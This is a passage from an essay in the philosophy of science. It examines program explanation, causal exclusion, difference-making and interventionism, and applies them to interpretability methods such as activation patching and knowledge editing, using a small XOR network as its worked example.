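If the right explanation depends on the question, perhaps structural explanations are only answers that suit certain people's interests. Turner, in a review of Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation*, wonders whether even a daft explanation would have some power in a suitably chosen contrast space. He criticises Garfinkel's principle that the pay attached to a social position depends on how strongly the people around it have organised, for example in unions. Turner points out that England was much more heavily unionised than the United States but was still no workers' paradise. He argues that the principle is false or incomplete as a general law. But if it holds only relative to the contrasts that interest Garfinkel, it is hard to see what it explains.

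One reply, which Haslanger draws from Garfinkel's account, is that the limits on the possibilities are features of the world and not just of the conversation. The instructor will give only one A, whether or not the person asking about Mary knows it. Anyone who treats all 3^50 results as open is mistaken about the class. Garfinkel also argues that only some objects of explanation yield stable causal relations, which gives us a reason to prefer certain questions. Turner thinks Garfinkel doesn't develop this second argument very far.

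The small network supports the first reply. People choose their questions, and Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* suggests that a research community's projects and background theories help determine which contrasts are worth explaining. But once someone has specified the alternative, arithmetic settles which factors made the difference. The −2 is irrelevant to the output on (1,0), whatever anyone's interests are. The name of the file that stores the weights makes no difference to any output, so it cannot explain any contrast between outputs.

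The questioner must still choose which limits to take for granted. A student who asks why there was only one A wants the curve explained, while one who asks why Mary got it usually takes the curve as given. The choice can have serious consequences. According to Turner, Garfinkel discusses an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that recommended lobotomies for rioters. The article argued that because some people riot and others don't, there must be some individual difference between them, which doctors could use to identify potential rioters in advance and treat them. Even if such a difference existed, it would explain why one person rioted and a neighbour didn't, but not why there was a riot at all.

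## Properties that ensure a cause without being one

Even when a questioner specifies the alternative, several true answers may remain, because we can describe the same fact in more or less detail. Suppose someone asks why the small network gave 1 rather than 0 on the input (1,0). We could answer that the first input was 1 and the second was 0, or just that the inputs differed. The shorter answer leaves out which input was on, but many people would find it the better explanation. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of such answers in *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990).

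### Jackson and Pettit's argument

Jackson and Pettit compare pairs of explanations of the same event. A square peg with one-inch sides won't go through a round hole one inch across. We can say this is because the peg is square, or because a particular part of the peg hit a particular part of the rim. We can say that a lump of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying, or because these particular atoms are. We can say that a sealed glass container cracked because the water inside was boiling, or because a certain molecule hit the glass hard enough. The more general explanations all seem good, yet the detailed ones seem to identify what caused the event.

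Jackson and Pettit call a property efficacious if it helps to produce the effect. They argue that a property F is not efficacious if there is a distinct property G that meets three conditions:

- F is efficacious only if G is.
- F does not help to produce G, in the way that an earlier cause in a chain helps to produce a later one.
- F does not combine with G to produce the effect, in the way that two people combine to push a car.

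The fact that some atoms or other are decaying could produce radiation only if the decay of the particular atoms did. That fact doesn't set off the particular decays, and it isn't an additional decay that emits radiation of its own. It is therefore not efficacious, and the same reasoning applies to the squareness of the peg and the boiling of the water.

A fourth assumption is that only efficacious properties are causally relevant. If so, squareness and boiling are irrelevant to the events they seem to explain, as are nearly all the properties that biologists, psychologists and economists study. Jackson and Pettit keep the three conditions but reject this assumption. They hold that a property can be relevant by ensuring that some efficacious property is present. For example, if the water is boiling, it is more or less certain that some molecule, no matter which, will hit the glass hard enough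 to crack it.

Jackson and Pettit compare such a property to a computer program, which can ensure that a list of names comes out in alphabetical order although the machine's circuits do all the moving. They therefore call an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation, and one that cites the efficacious properties a process explanation. A process explanation describes how the causal history actually went. They claim that a program explanation also describes how it might have gone. In any similar situation where some of the uranium atoms were decaying, particular decays would have produced the radiation, even if they were not these ones. It is not obvious that Lewis can count this as information about the event's causal history, since much of it concerns histories that never happened.

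Jackson and Pettit admit that fragility is an exception. A fragile glass is one with some structure that makes it break when struck. Anyone who knows that a glass broke when struck because of its molecular structure therefore learns almost nothing more from being told that it was fragile.

### The inputs differ

In the small network, "the inputs differ" is a program explanation of the output on (1,0). The fact that the inputs differ ensures that they are either (1,0) or (0,1), and the network outputs 1 for both. That fact can produce the output only if the particular values 1 and 0 do. It didn't cause those values, and it isn't a third input that the network adds to them.

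The fact that the inputs differ ensures the output only because of the weights. If we set the weight from the second input to the first hidden unit to 0 instead of 1, the network still gives 1 on (1,0) but gives 0 on (0,1). The fact that the inputs differ then no longer ensures any particular output. The property that "programs" for the output is a property of the input, and the network's structure connects the two. Program explanation therefore relies on structure but differs from structural explanation.

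Jackson and Pettit's distinction also depends on the level at which we start. An ordinary chip stores a unit's activation as a pattern of electrical charges, and many slightly different patterns would count as the same number. By the three conditions, the activation isn't efficacious either, because the charges produce the effect. A step-by-step trace of activations therefore looks like a process explanation compared with "the inputs differ", but is a program explanation compared with an account of the charges.

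### The causal exclusion problem

Jackson and Pettit concede that higher-level properties produce nothing, which invites the objection that such properties aren't causes at all. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this objection against non-reductive physicalism, a popular view of the mind. Its defenders hold that mental properties are not identical to physical ones, because different brain states can realise the same intention. They also hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, and that mental properties nevertheless cause behaviour.

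List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, summarise Kim's argument. Suppose a mental property causes some behaviour. If the physical world is causally closed, some physical property is also sufficient for that behaviour, presumably the one that realises the mental property. Kim then appeals to the exclusion principle: if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. The mental property therefore doesn't cause the behaviour. The argument isn't specific to minds. Given the weights, the input (1,0) is sufficient for an output of 1, and the fact that the inputs differ supervenes on that input, so Kim's principle implies that this fact doesn't cause the output.

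Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but citing it as the cause would wrongly suggest that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo concluded that the cause was the target's being red.

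### Difference-making

List and Menzies turn Yablo's idea into a test. On their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if two counterfactual conditions hold:

- In the closest possible situations where the property is present, the effect is present.
- In the closest possible situations where the property is absent, the effect is absent.

The closest situations are the ones most like the actual situation in the respects that matter. The condition on presence rules out causes that are too vague, and the condition on absence rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the condition on presence, because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the condition on absence, because 200 mg would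 also have cured the patient.

List and Menzies apply the test to an experiment at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. The researchers' program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing can have the same average rate and so encode the same intention. List and Menzies suppose that if the actual sequence had not occurred, another one encoding that intention would have, and the monkey would have made the same movement. If so, it was the intention that made a difference to the movement, not the exact sequence of firing.

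They then prove generally that when a higher-level property makes a difference to an effect, it excludes the lower-level property that realises it if and only if the effect still occurs in some of the closest situations where the lower-level property is absent and the higher-level one is present. If the effect occurs in none of those situations, both properties are causes. Whether one level excludes the other therefore depends on the particular system, and the excluded level is sometimes the lower one.

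Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because he takes causation to be production. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is. If it means only that one thing reliably guarantees another, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. This challenge is reasonable in the philosophy of mind but less convincing for a computer, where the values 1 and 0 produced the network's output step by step, and the fact that they differed did not produce it. List and Menzies show that a higher-level property can make a difference to an effect, which is compatible with Kim's view that the property produces nothing.

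### Which alternatives are closest

The fact that the inputs differ meets both of List and Menzies's conditions for causing the output of 1. Both pairs with differing inputs give 1 and both with matching inputs give 0, so it doesn't matter which pairs count as closest.

The more specific fact that the input was (1,0) meets the condition on presence, but whether it meets the condition on absence depends on what the input would otherwise have been. If we measure closeness by how many inputs have changed, the nearest alternatives are (0,0) and (1,1). Both give 0, so the specific input makes a difference too, and neither fact excludes the other. But suppose the person supplying the inputs always turns on exactly one and tosses a coin to decide which. The nearest alternative is then (0,1), which also gives 1. Although the network and the run are the same as before, the specific input now fails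 the test, and the fact that the inputs differ excludes it.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects to this kind of dependence. In his version of the pigeon case, scientists put one crimson disk and one blue disk in a box and show the pigeon one drawn at random, which happens to be crimson. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. The crimson colour now counts as a cause, although it seems just as superfluous as before. The objection is persuasive because the contents of the box don't affect which colours the pigeon responds to. For the same reason, how someone chooses the inputs should not affect which input feature explains the network's output.

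Dennett's two boxes have the same problem. Suppose a true sentence from box A turns on the red light. If the closest alternatives are strings that differ from it by a single bit, nearly all of them would have turned on the amber light, so the exact string made a difference. But if the closest alternatives are the other true sentences box A might have picked, the light would have been red anyway, so the exact string made no difference. On either choice of alternatives, the truth of the sentence made a difference, rare errors aside. List and Menzies can therefore say that truth helps to explain a single flash as well as the pattern.

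Jäger's other objection concerns the condition on presence. If the actual situation were closer to itself than any other, this condition would be trivially true whenever the property and the effect both occur. List and Menzies therefore count some other situations as equally close, but Jäger argues that they have no principled way to say how many. For example, the altered network gives 1 on (1,0) and 0 on (0,1). On (1,0), the fact that the inputs differ seems too vague to be the cause of the output, but it fails the test only if a run on (0,1) counts as equally close.

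Jäger builds on Yablo's proposal and requires a cause to meet two conditions. First, it must be *required* for the effect. A specific event is required only if the effect would not have occurred had something more general happened without it. The input (1,0) fails this test regardless of how the inputs were chosen, because (0,1) would also have produced an output of 1. Second, a cause must be *enough*, which means that no more specific event is required. A red target is not enough by itself, because the pigeon must also be able to move. Jäger accepts that a full cause will therefore be a long conjunction of facts.

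For the network, that conjunction has to include some of the structure, such as the weight of 1 from the first hidden unit to the output, but it leaves out the idle −2. The second hidden unit's bias is −1, but on (1,0) any lower bias would also have kept that unit at 0, so the proportional description is a bias of −1 or less. Explaining the whole XOR pattern requires the exact value because, with the other numbers fixed, the output on (1,1) is 0 only if the bias is −1.

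On Jäger's account, the exclusion principle is true of difference-making causes after all, because at most one of a property and its realiser is both necessary and sufficient for the effect. The higher-level property can still be the cause.

### How much detail to leave out

Jäger has to exclude artificial either-or properties. If the pigeon also pecks at anything with a worm on it, then it would have pecked at a target that was "red or wormy" without being red, so redness would no longer be required. But "the inputs differ" is also an either-or property, since it amounts to "(1,0) or (0,1)", so Jäger needs a reason to allow it while excluding "red or wormy". He suggests that the either-or properties to exclude are those much less natural than their parts, but he leaves the exact definition open.

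Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't select the right level of explanation without some such restriction. She is criticising James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if we could change Y by manipulating X, and who allows almost anything with two possible values to count as X. Suppose a car crashes when it takes a bend at 50 mph, but would have been safe at 30 mph or less. "It was going faster than 30" seems more proportional than "it was going at 50". But if the variable has only two values, 50 mph and 20 mph, then changing one to the other changes whether the car crashes, and the exact speed fits the effect just as well. We could require the values to cover every possibility, but Franklin-Hall argues that this would favour explanations so general that they are nearly empty. In the network's case,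 the explanation would be that the inputs and weights were in one of the combinations that give 1.

Perhaps, then, omitting detail does not in itself improve an explanation. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley 2020) divides an explanation into a basis, which states the particular facts, and a link, a conditional that connects them to the outcome. Bradley argues that both parts should be as informative as possible. In one of Jackson and Pettit's examples, Bob's cough annoys an orchestra conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The best basis is that Bob coughed, and the best link is that if *anyone* coughs, the conductor gets annoyed, because this is more informative than the same conditional about Bob. For the network, the basis should state that the input was (1,0), and the link should state that the output is 1 whenever the inputs differ.

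This removes much of the conflict between the detailed answer and the short one, since we can give both. It also explains the boiling water example. "The water was boiling" seems better than a statement about one fast molecule, but Bradley points out that the two differ in more than detail. The statement about the molecule leaves out all the others, and that molecule might have been moving fast by chance. A description of enough molecules to guarantee that the water was boiling would be at least as good a basis as "boiling".

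Bradley also claims that more detail *always* improves the basis, which is harder to accept. He says that an explanation of Socrates' death from hemlock improves if we add that Socrates held the cup in his left hand, because this would help someone who believed that a god gives the antidote to everyone who drinks with the right hand. By this reasoning, even the name of the weights file would improve an explanation of the network's output. Bradley attributes our reluctance to the practical limits of conversation, not to the quality of the explanation. Other philosophers doubt that we can separate the two so cleanly. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts from the communicative side of explanation, whereas Woodward treats proportionality as independent of the conversation. In any case, information that helps only someone with a false theory of the network seems a poor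 model of explanatory detail in general.

### What a program explanation adds

Jackson and Pettit's exception for fragility covers more cases than it first seems to. Bradley discusses the old joke that morphine puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Substances with dormitive powers put people to sleep by definition, so this link gives no information about the world. In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernández (2010) argue that Jackson and Pettit overlook the difference between higher-level and higher-order properties, and that Jackson and Pettit's account works for higher-level properties but not for most explanations that cite higher-order ones. A higher-order property, such as fragility, is usually defined as the property of having some other property that plays a certain role.

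The objection applies to a common way of explaining what networks do. "It gave 1 on (1,0) because it computes XOR" cites a higher-order property, that of having some arrangement that produces the XOR outputs. Any network with that property gives 1 on (1,0) by definition, so we learn what the network does on other inputs but not why it does any of it. "It gave 1 because the inputs differed" is more informative, because the link between differing inputs and an output of 1 could have been false, as it is in the network with the altered weight.

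Mariam Thalos makes a more basic complaint in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998). She argues that Jackson and Pettit meant to show how the social sciences can be legitimate alongside physics, but that they do not treat this problem "in any importantly new way". In *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (2002), Demeter reports a similar charge from Kim, who thinks that program explanation gives higher-level properties only informational relevance. Demeter believes that Kim is mistaken.

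Uskali Mäki, in *Explanatory Ecumenism and Economics Imperialism* (2002), considers whether Jackson and Pettit's tolerance of explanations at several levels can help decide how far economists should extend their methods into other social sciences. That tolerance seems unlikely to help much, because two explanations can both be of a legitimate kind even when one is false, and finding out which is false takes evidence about the case. In *The Program Model, Difference-Makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Pettit again offers the program model as an answer to Kim and relates it to accounts based on difference-making.

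Thalos and Kim seem to be right about causal power. Once Jackson and Pettit have granted that the particular values do all the producing, calling the fact that the inputs differ "relevant" doesn't give it any causal power. But Kim's word "only" understates the value of the information. Suppose we want to know why the network gave 1 on (1,0) rather than 0, the output it gives on (0,0) and (1,1). The run on (1,0) differs from the run on (0,0) in that the first input was on, and from the run on (1,1) in that the second input was off. Neither of these facts explains both differences in output, because the first input is also on in (1,1) and the second is also off in (0,0). The fact that the inputs differed explains both. The trace of activations on (1,0) doesn't show this, but anyone who has the weights can work it out.

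## Testing dependence by intervention, and whether structure is one more cause

Anyone with the small network's weights can work out what it would have done with other inputs or other weights. Questions about what would have happened under different conditions are central to interventionism, James Woodward's theory of causation and explanation, which has also become the usual philosophical basis for experiments on neural networks.

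### What counts as an intervention

Interventionism treats causes and effects as variables, each with at least two possible values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example. Ross points out that we don't have to be able to carry out the intervention, as long as we can work out what it would do.

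The small network shows why the change must work only through C. Suppose we test how the second hidden unit affects the output by switching the input from (1,0) to (1,1). The unit rises from 0 to 1 and the output falls by 1. But the switch also raised the first hidden unit, which pushed the output up, so it was not an intervention on the second unit. If we instead keep the input at (1,0) and raise only the second unit to 1, the output falls from 1 to −1, so the unit's own effect is −2.

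For Woodward, an explanation must imply the outcome and also let us answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. We can use Coulomb's law to calculate the strength of the field, and also what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because changing it wouldn't affect the field.

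Generalisations differ in the range of changes under which they still hold, which Woodward calls invariance. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it, but only up to a limit. Similarly, "the network gives 1 when its inputs differ" is true if each input is 0 or 1, but false for the inputs (0.5, 0), which give 0.5. The rules for the individual units hold for these inputs too.

### The network as structural equations

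We can write those rules as four equations:

s = x1 + x2

h1 = max(0, s)

h2 = max(0, s − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

Each equation gives the value of the variable on the left in terms of its direct causes. The equations have a direction, unlike those in school algebra. Changing h2 changes y, but overwriting y would not change h2. To represent an intervention on h2, we replace its equation with a fixed number and keep the other three equations.

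Statisticians and economists call these structural equations, because each describes a mechanism that should keep working when someone interferes with the others. "Structural" here has a different meaning from the one in "structural explanation". If we put in x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, then solve the equations in order, we get the event-causal explanation of that run.

The weights appear here as fixed numbers, so we can't yet ask whether the −2 causes anything. If we rewrite the last equation as y = v × h1 + w × h2, with v = 1 and w = −2, the weights become variables. Then w is a cause of y, because changing it changes the output on (1,1), though not on (1,0). Interventionism doesn't require a variable to stand for an event, so a lasting arrangement can be a cause too.

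Some philosophers object that Woodward never says what makes such what-if claims true. Interventionists reply that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough. That reply seems adequate for a network, because its equations and the hardware that runs them account for every what-if claim about its outputs.

### Changing an activation and changing a weight

Intervening on an activation changes an event in one run. If we force h2 to 0 while the network processes (1,1), it outputs 2 instead of 0, but the next run on (1,1) gives 0 again. Intervening on a weight changes the structure. If we set w to 0, the network also outputs 2 on (1,1), and it will do so every time until someone changes the weight back.

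We therefore can't tell from a single output which of the two changes someone made. If someone forces h2 to 0 in every run, we can't tell from the whole table either, because the network then only counts its inputs, as it does when w is 0.

Interventions on activations can also create combinations that the structure normally rules out. For example, forcing h2 to 0 on (1,1) leaves h1 at 2. This is informative because it separates two units that otherwise move together, but it puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself.

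### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching applies this idea to large models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. It is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in this context.

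In the small network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on (1,1) and save the activations, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The output is 0.
2. Run it on (1,0). The activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is 1.
3. Run it on (1,0) again, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and compute the output.

Researchers often report the share of the gap between the two original outputs that the patch closes. Here the gap is from 1 to 0.

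| Copied from the (1,1) run | h1 | h2 | Output | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| h1 only | 2 | 0 | 2 | −100% |
| h2 only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 200% |
| h1 and h2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Neither activation reproduces the output of 0 by itself. Copying only h2 overshoots 0, and copying only h1 moves the output away from 0, although both units are working normally. A researcher who patched only h2 would find a very large effect and might miss that h2 works by cancelling h1.

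Patching one component at a time has a further weakness, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine. If patching a component changes a score by 0.5, would it still do so after something earlier in the model had changed? Researchers often assume that it would when they assemble separate measurements into an account of a mechanism. To test this, Kadu and colleagues compare the output in four conditions, with both components changed, each changed alone, and neither changed:

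T = Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither).

If T is 0, the second component's effect is the same whether or not the first has changed. In the small network, T = 0 − 2 − (−1) + 1 = 0, so copying h2 has the same effect whether h1 is 1 or 2. If the output unit also applied a ReLU, turning negative totals into 0, the network would still compute XOR, but copying h2 would lower the output by 1 when h1 is 1 and by 2 when h1 is 2, so T would be −1.

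Kadu and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one example sentence, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone the model has to name. Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output, and earlier heads reduce their attention to "John". In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. This is encouraging, but the test held the copying head's output at chosen values, so it left out the main way the earlier heads are thought to matter, which is by changing that output.

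### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

A patching experiment changes activations, but people often want to draw conclusions about weights. Around 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where language models store facts, then used a method called ROME to edit the weights at those layers. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

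Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To trace a fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of its subject. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Separately, they used ROME to edit the weights at each of nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

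If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. In all of these, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. They concluded that tracing shows where a run carries information about a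 fact, and that this is a different question from where best to intervene to change the fact.

Later work has mostly supported them:

- Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made a model more truthful than the same edits to random heads did. But when they searched for the best possible edit, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each as effective as training across all the heads.
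- Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing every fact at one well-chosen layer usually worked nearly as well as finding the best layer for each fact. On one set of biographical facts, the fixed layer scored 83% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 69% when tracing chose the layer.
- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

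Tracing and editing success do sometimes agree. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. In one of them, the layers ranked almost the same by tracing as by editing success, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

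### From traces to structure

The small network shows why such mismatches are possible. Suppose we want to edit its output on (1,1) from 0 to 1. We could change w from −2 to −1, or change the second hidden unit's bias from −1 to −1.5, which lowers h2 to 0.5. Either edit leaves the other three outputs as they were. Changing v from 1 to 1.5 also gives 1 on (1,1), but it makes the outputs on (0,1) and (1,0) wrong. Edits at several places can therefore succeed, so the success of one doesn't show that the original answer was stored there. We also can't determine which edit to choose from the trace of the run on (1,1).

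Activation patching supports a claim about what an output depended on in a particular run. To support a claim about weights, we need at least to change the weights and compare the results with those of changes elsewhere. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do this with a base model and an instruction-trained version that has the same architecture. They give both models the same input and copy one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model. They then measure how far this restores an internal signal associated with following the instruction.

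For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in the early layers, with limited overlap between the two. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the neurons' weights help create the signal and the heads gather it and pass it on. If so, someone relying on activations alone would have misidentified the source of the behaviour.

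By Woodward's test, a weight is a cause of an output if altering the weight would change the output. A great many weights in a large model meet this condition, so even weight patching does not show that a behaviour is "in" the weights it identifies. Under interventionism, structure can be a cause, but the theory does not specify what, if anything, distinguishes it from other causes.

### Ross's causal constraints

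Ross uses interventionism to argue that social structures explain outcomes by causing them. In one of her examples, taken from Haslanger, Jason is poor and takes the first bus to a factory job that starts at 6 a.m. The city cancels the route, he can't arrive on time, and he loses the job. If the bus had still been running, he would have kept the job, so the missing bus caused the loss. An account of causation based on connected processes has trouble with this case, because no process runs from an absent bus to the job loss.

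Jason's own choices are causes too, since he would also have lost the job if the bus had been running and he had decided not to take it. Ross calls structure and individual *interacting* causes, meaning that the influence of each depends on the state of the other. For example, a torch's switch controls the bulb only if the battery is in, and putting in the battery lights the bulb only if the switch is on. A television's power button and remote control, by contrast, work independently. In the small network, the weight and the activation interact through the term w × h2, because changing one has no effect if the other is 0.

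In Ross's view, structure differs from other causes because it acts as a causal constraint, a cause that limits which outcomes are possible. People tend to think of a constraint as external to the process it limits. It is more fixed than the other causes, and it guides the outcome rather than triggering it. An extreme constraint leaves only one outcome, as the cancelled bus did for Jason. A strong constraint makes some outcomes much easier than others, as when the nearest shop selling fresh food is five miles away and a fast-food restaurant is close by.

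Ross adopts the idea of constraint from Haslanger but rejects her claim that structures explain in the way wholes explain their parts. Her first objection is that changing a cause must not be the same act as changing its effect. In Haslanger's example, a dog treat is inside a ball. Nobody can move the ball without also moving the treat, so the ball's location can't be a cause of the treat's location. Ross's second objection is that most wholes are irrelevant. Jason belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and none of these explains why he lost his job.

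Haslanger had already excluded wholes whose parts don't constrain one another, which weakens the second objection. But then the constraints seem to provide the explanation, as Ross says. The first objection also applies to networks. "It computes XOR" describes the whole pattern of outputs, so changing that fact means changing at least one output. The value of w is distinct from the outputs, so we can change it and see what happens to them.

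### Do weights fit the description?

Weights clearly limit outcomes. With its usual weights, the small network can't produce an output above 1 from any input, even if we allow inputs other than 0 and 1, because the output rises with s until s reaches 1 and then falls. If w were 0, the limit would disappear. A language model's weights are more often a strong constraint than an absolute limit, since they give every possible next token some probability but make a few far more likely than the rest. Events limit outcomes too. Once h1 is 0 in a given run, the output can't be above 0.

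Being external fits a network's weights less well, because they are part of the network, whereas a bus timetable is separate from Jason. Calling the weights external to the *run*, because nothing that happens in a run sets them, would not distinguish them from triggers. Nothing in the run sets the inputs either, and an input is the standard example of a trigger. Ross says only that people often conceive of constraints as external, so this feature reflects our habits of thought as much as the system.

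Whether weights are fixed depends on the period we consider. They stay fixed during a run while activations change, but training changes them, often using examples that may stay the same. Ross makes a similar point about public policy, which people can change, though usually not in the time it takes someone to choose among the options it leaves open. If we keep the input at (1,1) and change w from 0 to −2, the output drops from 2 to 0. Here the change to the weight is the trigger, and the input is the fixed background that determines its effect.

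The four marks therefore distinguish structure from ordinary causes only by degree, or relative to a choice of period. This is consistent with Ross's main claim that structure is a cause, but it counts against using these marks to treat structural explanation as a separate kind of explanation. Even the contrast between changing one run and changing all of them is less sharp than it seems, because holding h2 at 0 permanently becomes a lasting arrangement and so part of the network's structure.

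Ross's idea of an extreme constraint gives a clearer test of when structure should get most of the credit. We can ask whether any change to the other cause would have produced the alternative outcome. No input would have made the network's output exceed 1, so the explanation of why it didn't has to cite the weights. The network output 0 on (1,1), but a different input would have made it output 1, so the input and the weights share the credit for that result. This is a difference in kind, but it depends on the question being asked and doesn't hold for weights in general.

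In both cases someone could change the weights and see a different result, so the explanation remains causal by Woodward's standard. Ross leaves open whether other structural explanations, such as those that cite a mathematical feature of a network, are non-causal.

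## Explaining by mathematical and topological constraint

Some outcomes would have been the same whatever the input, the weights or the course of training. For example, a network with too few units for its task is bound to fail, and sometimes we can prove this. Such cases are the best candidates for non-causal structural explanations.

### Lange on what had to happen

In the eighteenth century, Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed why. Each pass through an area uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so an area with an odd number of bridges must be where the walk starts or ends. A walk has only one start and one end, but all four areas had an odd number of bridges (one had five and the others three).

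Lange (2013) argues in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* that an explanation like this cites facts that are "modally stronger" than causal laws, meaning necessary to a higher degree. Gravity might have been weaker, but even then nobody could have completed the walk. The explanation can still mention causes and laws of nature, but Lange calls it non-causal because its force comes from facts that hold for any possible system of causes.

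This kind of explanation applies to single events as well as to patterns. Suppose Marta tries the walk and fails. We could trace her route to the point where she ran out of uncrossed bridges, and that would explain why she got stuck there and not somewhere else, while Euler's argument explains why she got stuck at all.

Physics has similar explanations. In *Dynamical versus structural explanations in scientific revolutions*, Dorato contrasts dynamical explanations, which cite forces, with structural ones, which cite the symmetries of space and time. Aristotle's followers asked what keeps an arrow moving after it leaves the bow, and some thought the air pushed it from behind. After Newton, only changes in motion needed a force. Dorato sees the same shift in special relativity, where the shortening of moving rods follows from the geometry of spacetime, and in general relativity, where free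 fall no longer needs a force.

Dorato leaves open whether structural accounts explain these phenomena or show that they need no explanation. For a network that cannot succeed, both options are right, but about different questions. The structural account explains why the network failed, which is that it had too few units. It also shows that we don't need to explain what went wrong during training, because that question, like asking what pushes the arrow, assumes a cause that need not exist.

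### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

The small network has two hidden units. To see whether a single unit could do the same job, take a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b is above 0 and otherwise outputs 0. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

- (0,0) gives 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1,1) gives 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0.
- (1,0) gives 1, so w1 + b > 0.
- (0,1) gives 1, so w2 + b > 0.

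Adding the conditions for (0,0) and (1,1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the conditions for (1,0) and (0,1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and bias works.

Suppose someone trains such a unit on all four inputs and it gets (1,1) wrong. Its training history may explain why it got that input wrong rather than (0,0). But the history can't explain why it got at least one input wrong, since every possible history would have ended that way.

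The proof applies to any monotone function (one that never changes direction), not just a sharp threshold. Before the unit applies its function, its totals for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same midpoint as its totals for (1,0) and (0,1), so one pair of totals lies within the range of the other. If a monotone function has the same value at both ends of a range, it has that value everywhere in between, so it can't give 0 for one pair and 1 for the other. ReLU is monotone, so a single ReLU unit fails too.

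A single unit with a non-monotone function can compute XOR. If s is the sum of the two inputs, then 1 − |s − 1| gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2. The small network computes the same function on its four input pairs, but it needs two monotone units to do so. The obstacle is therefore the combination of a single unit and a monotone function.

### Olah's classifier

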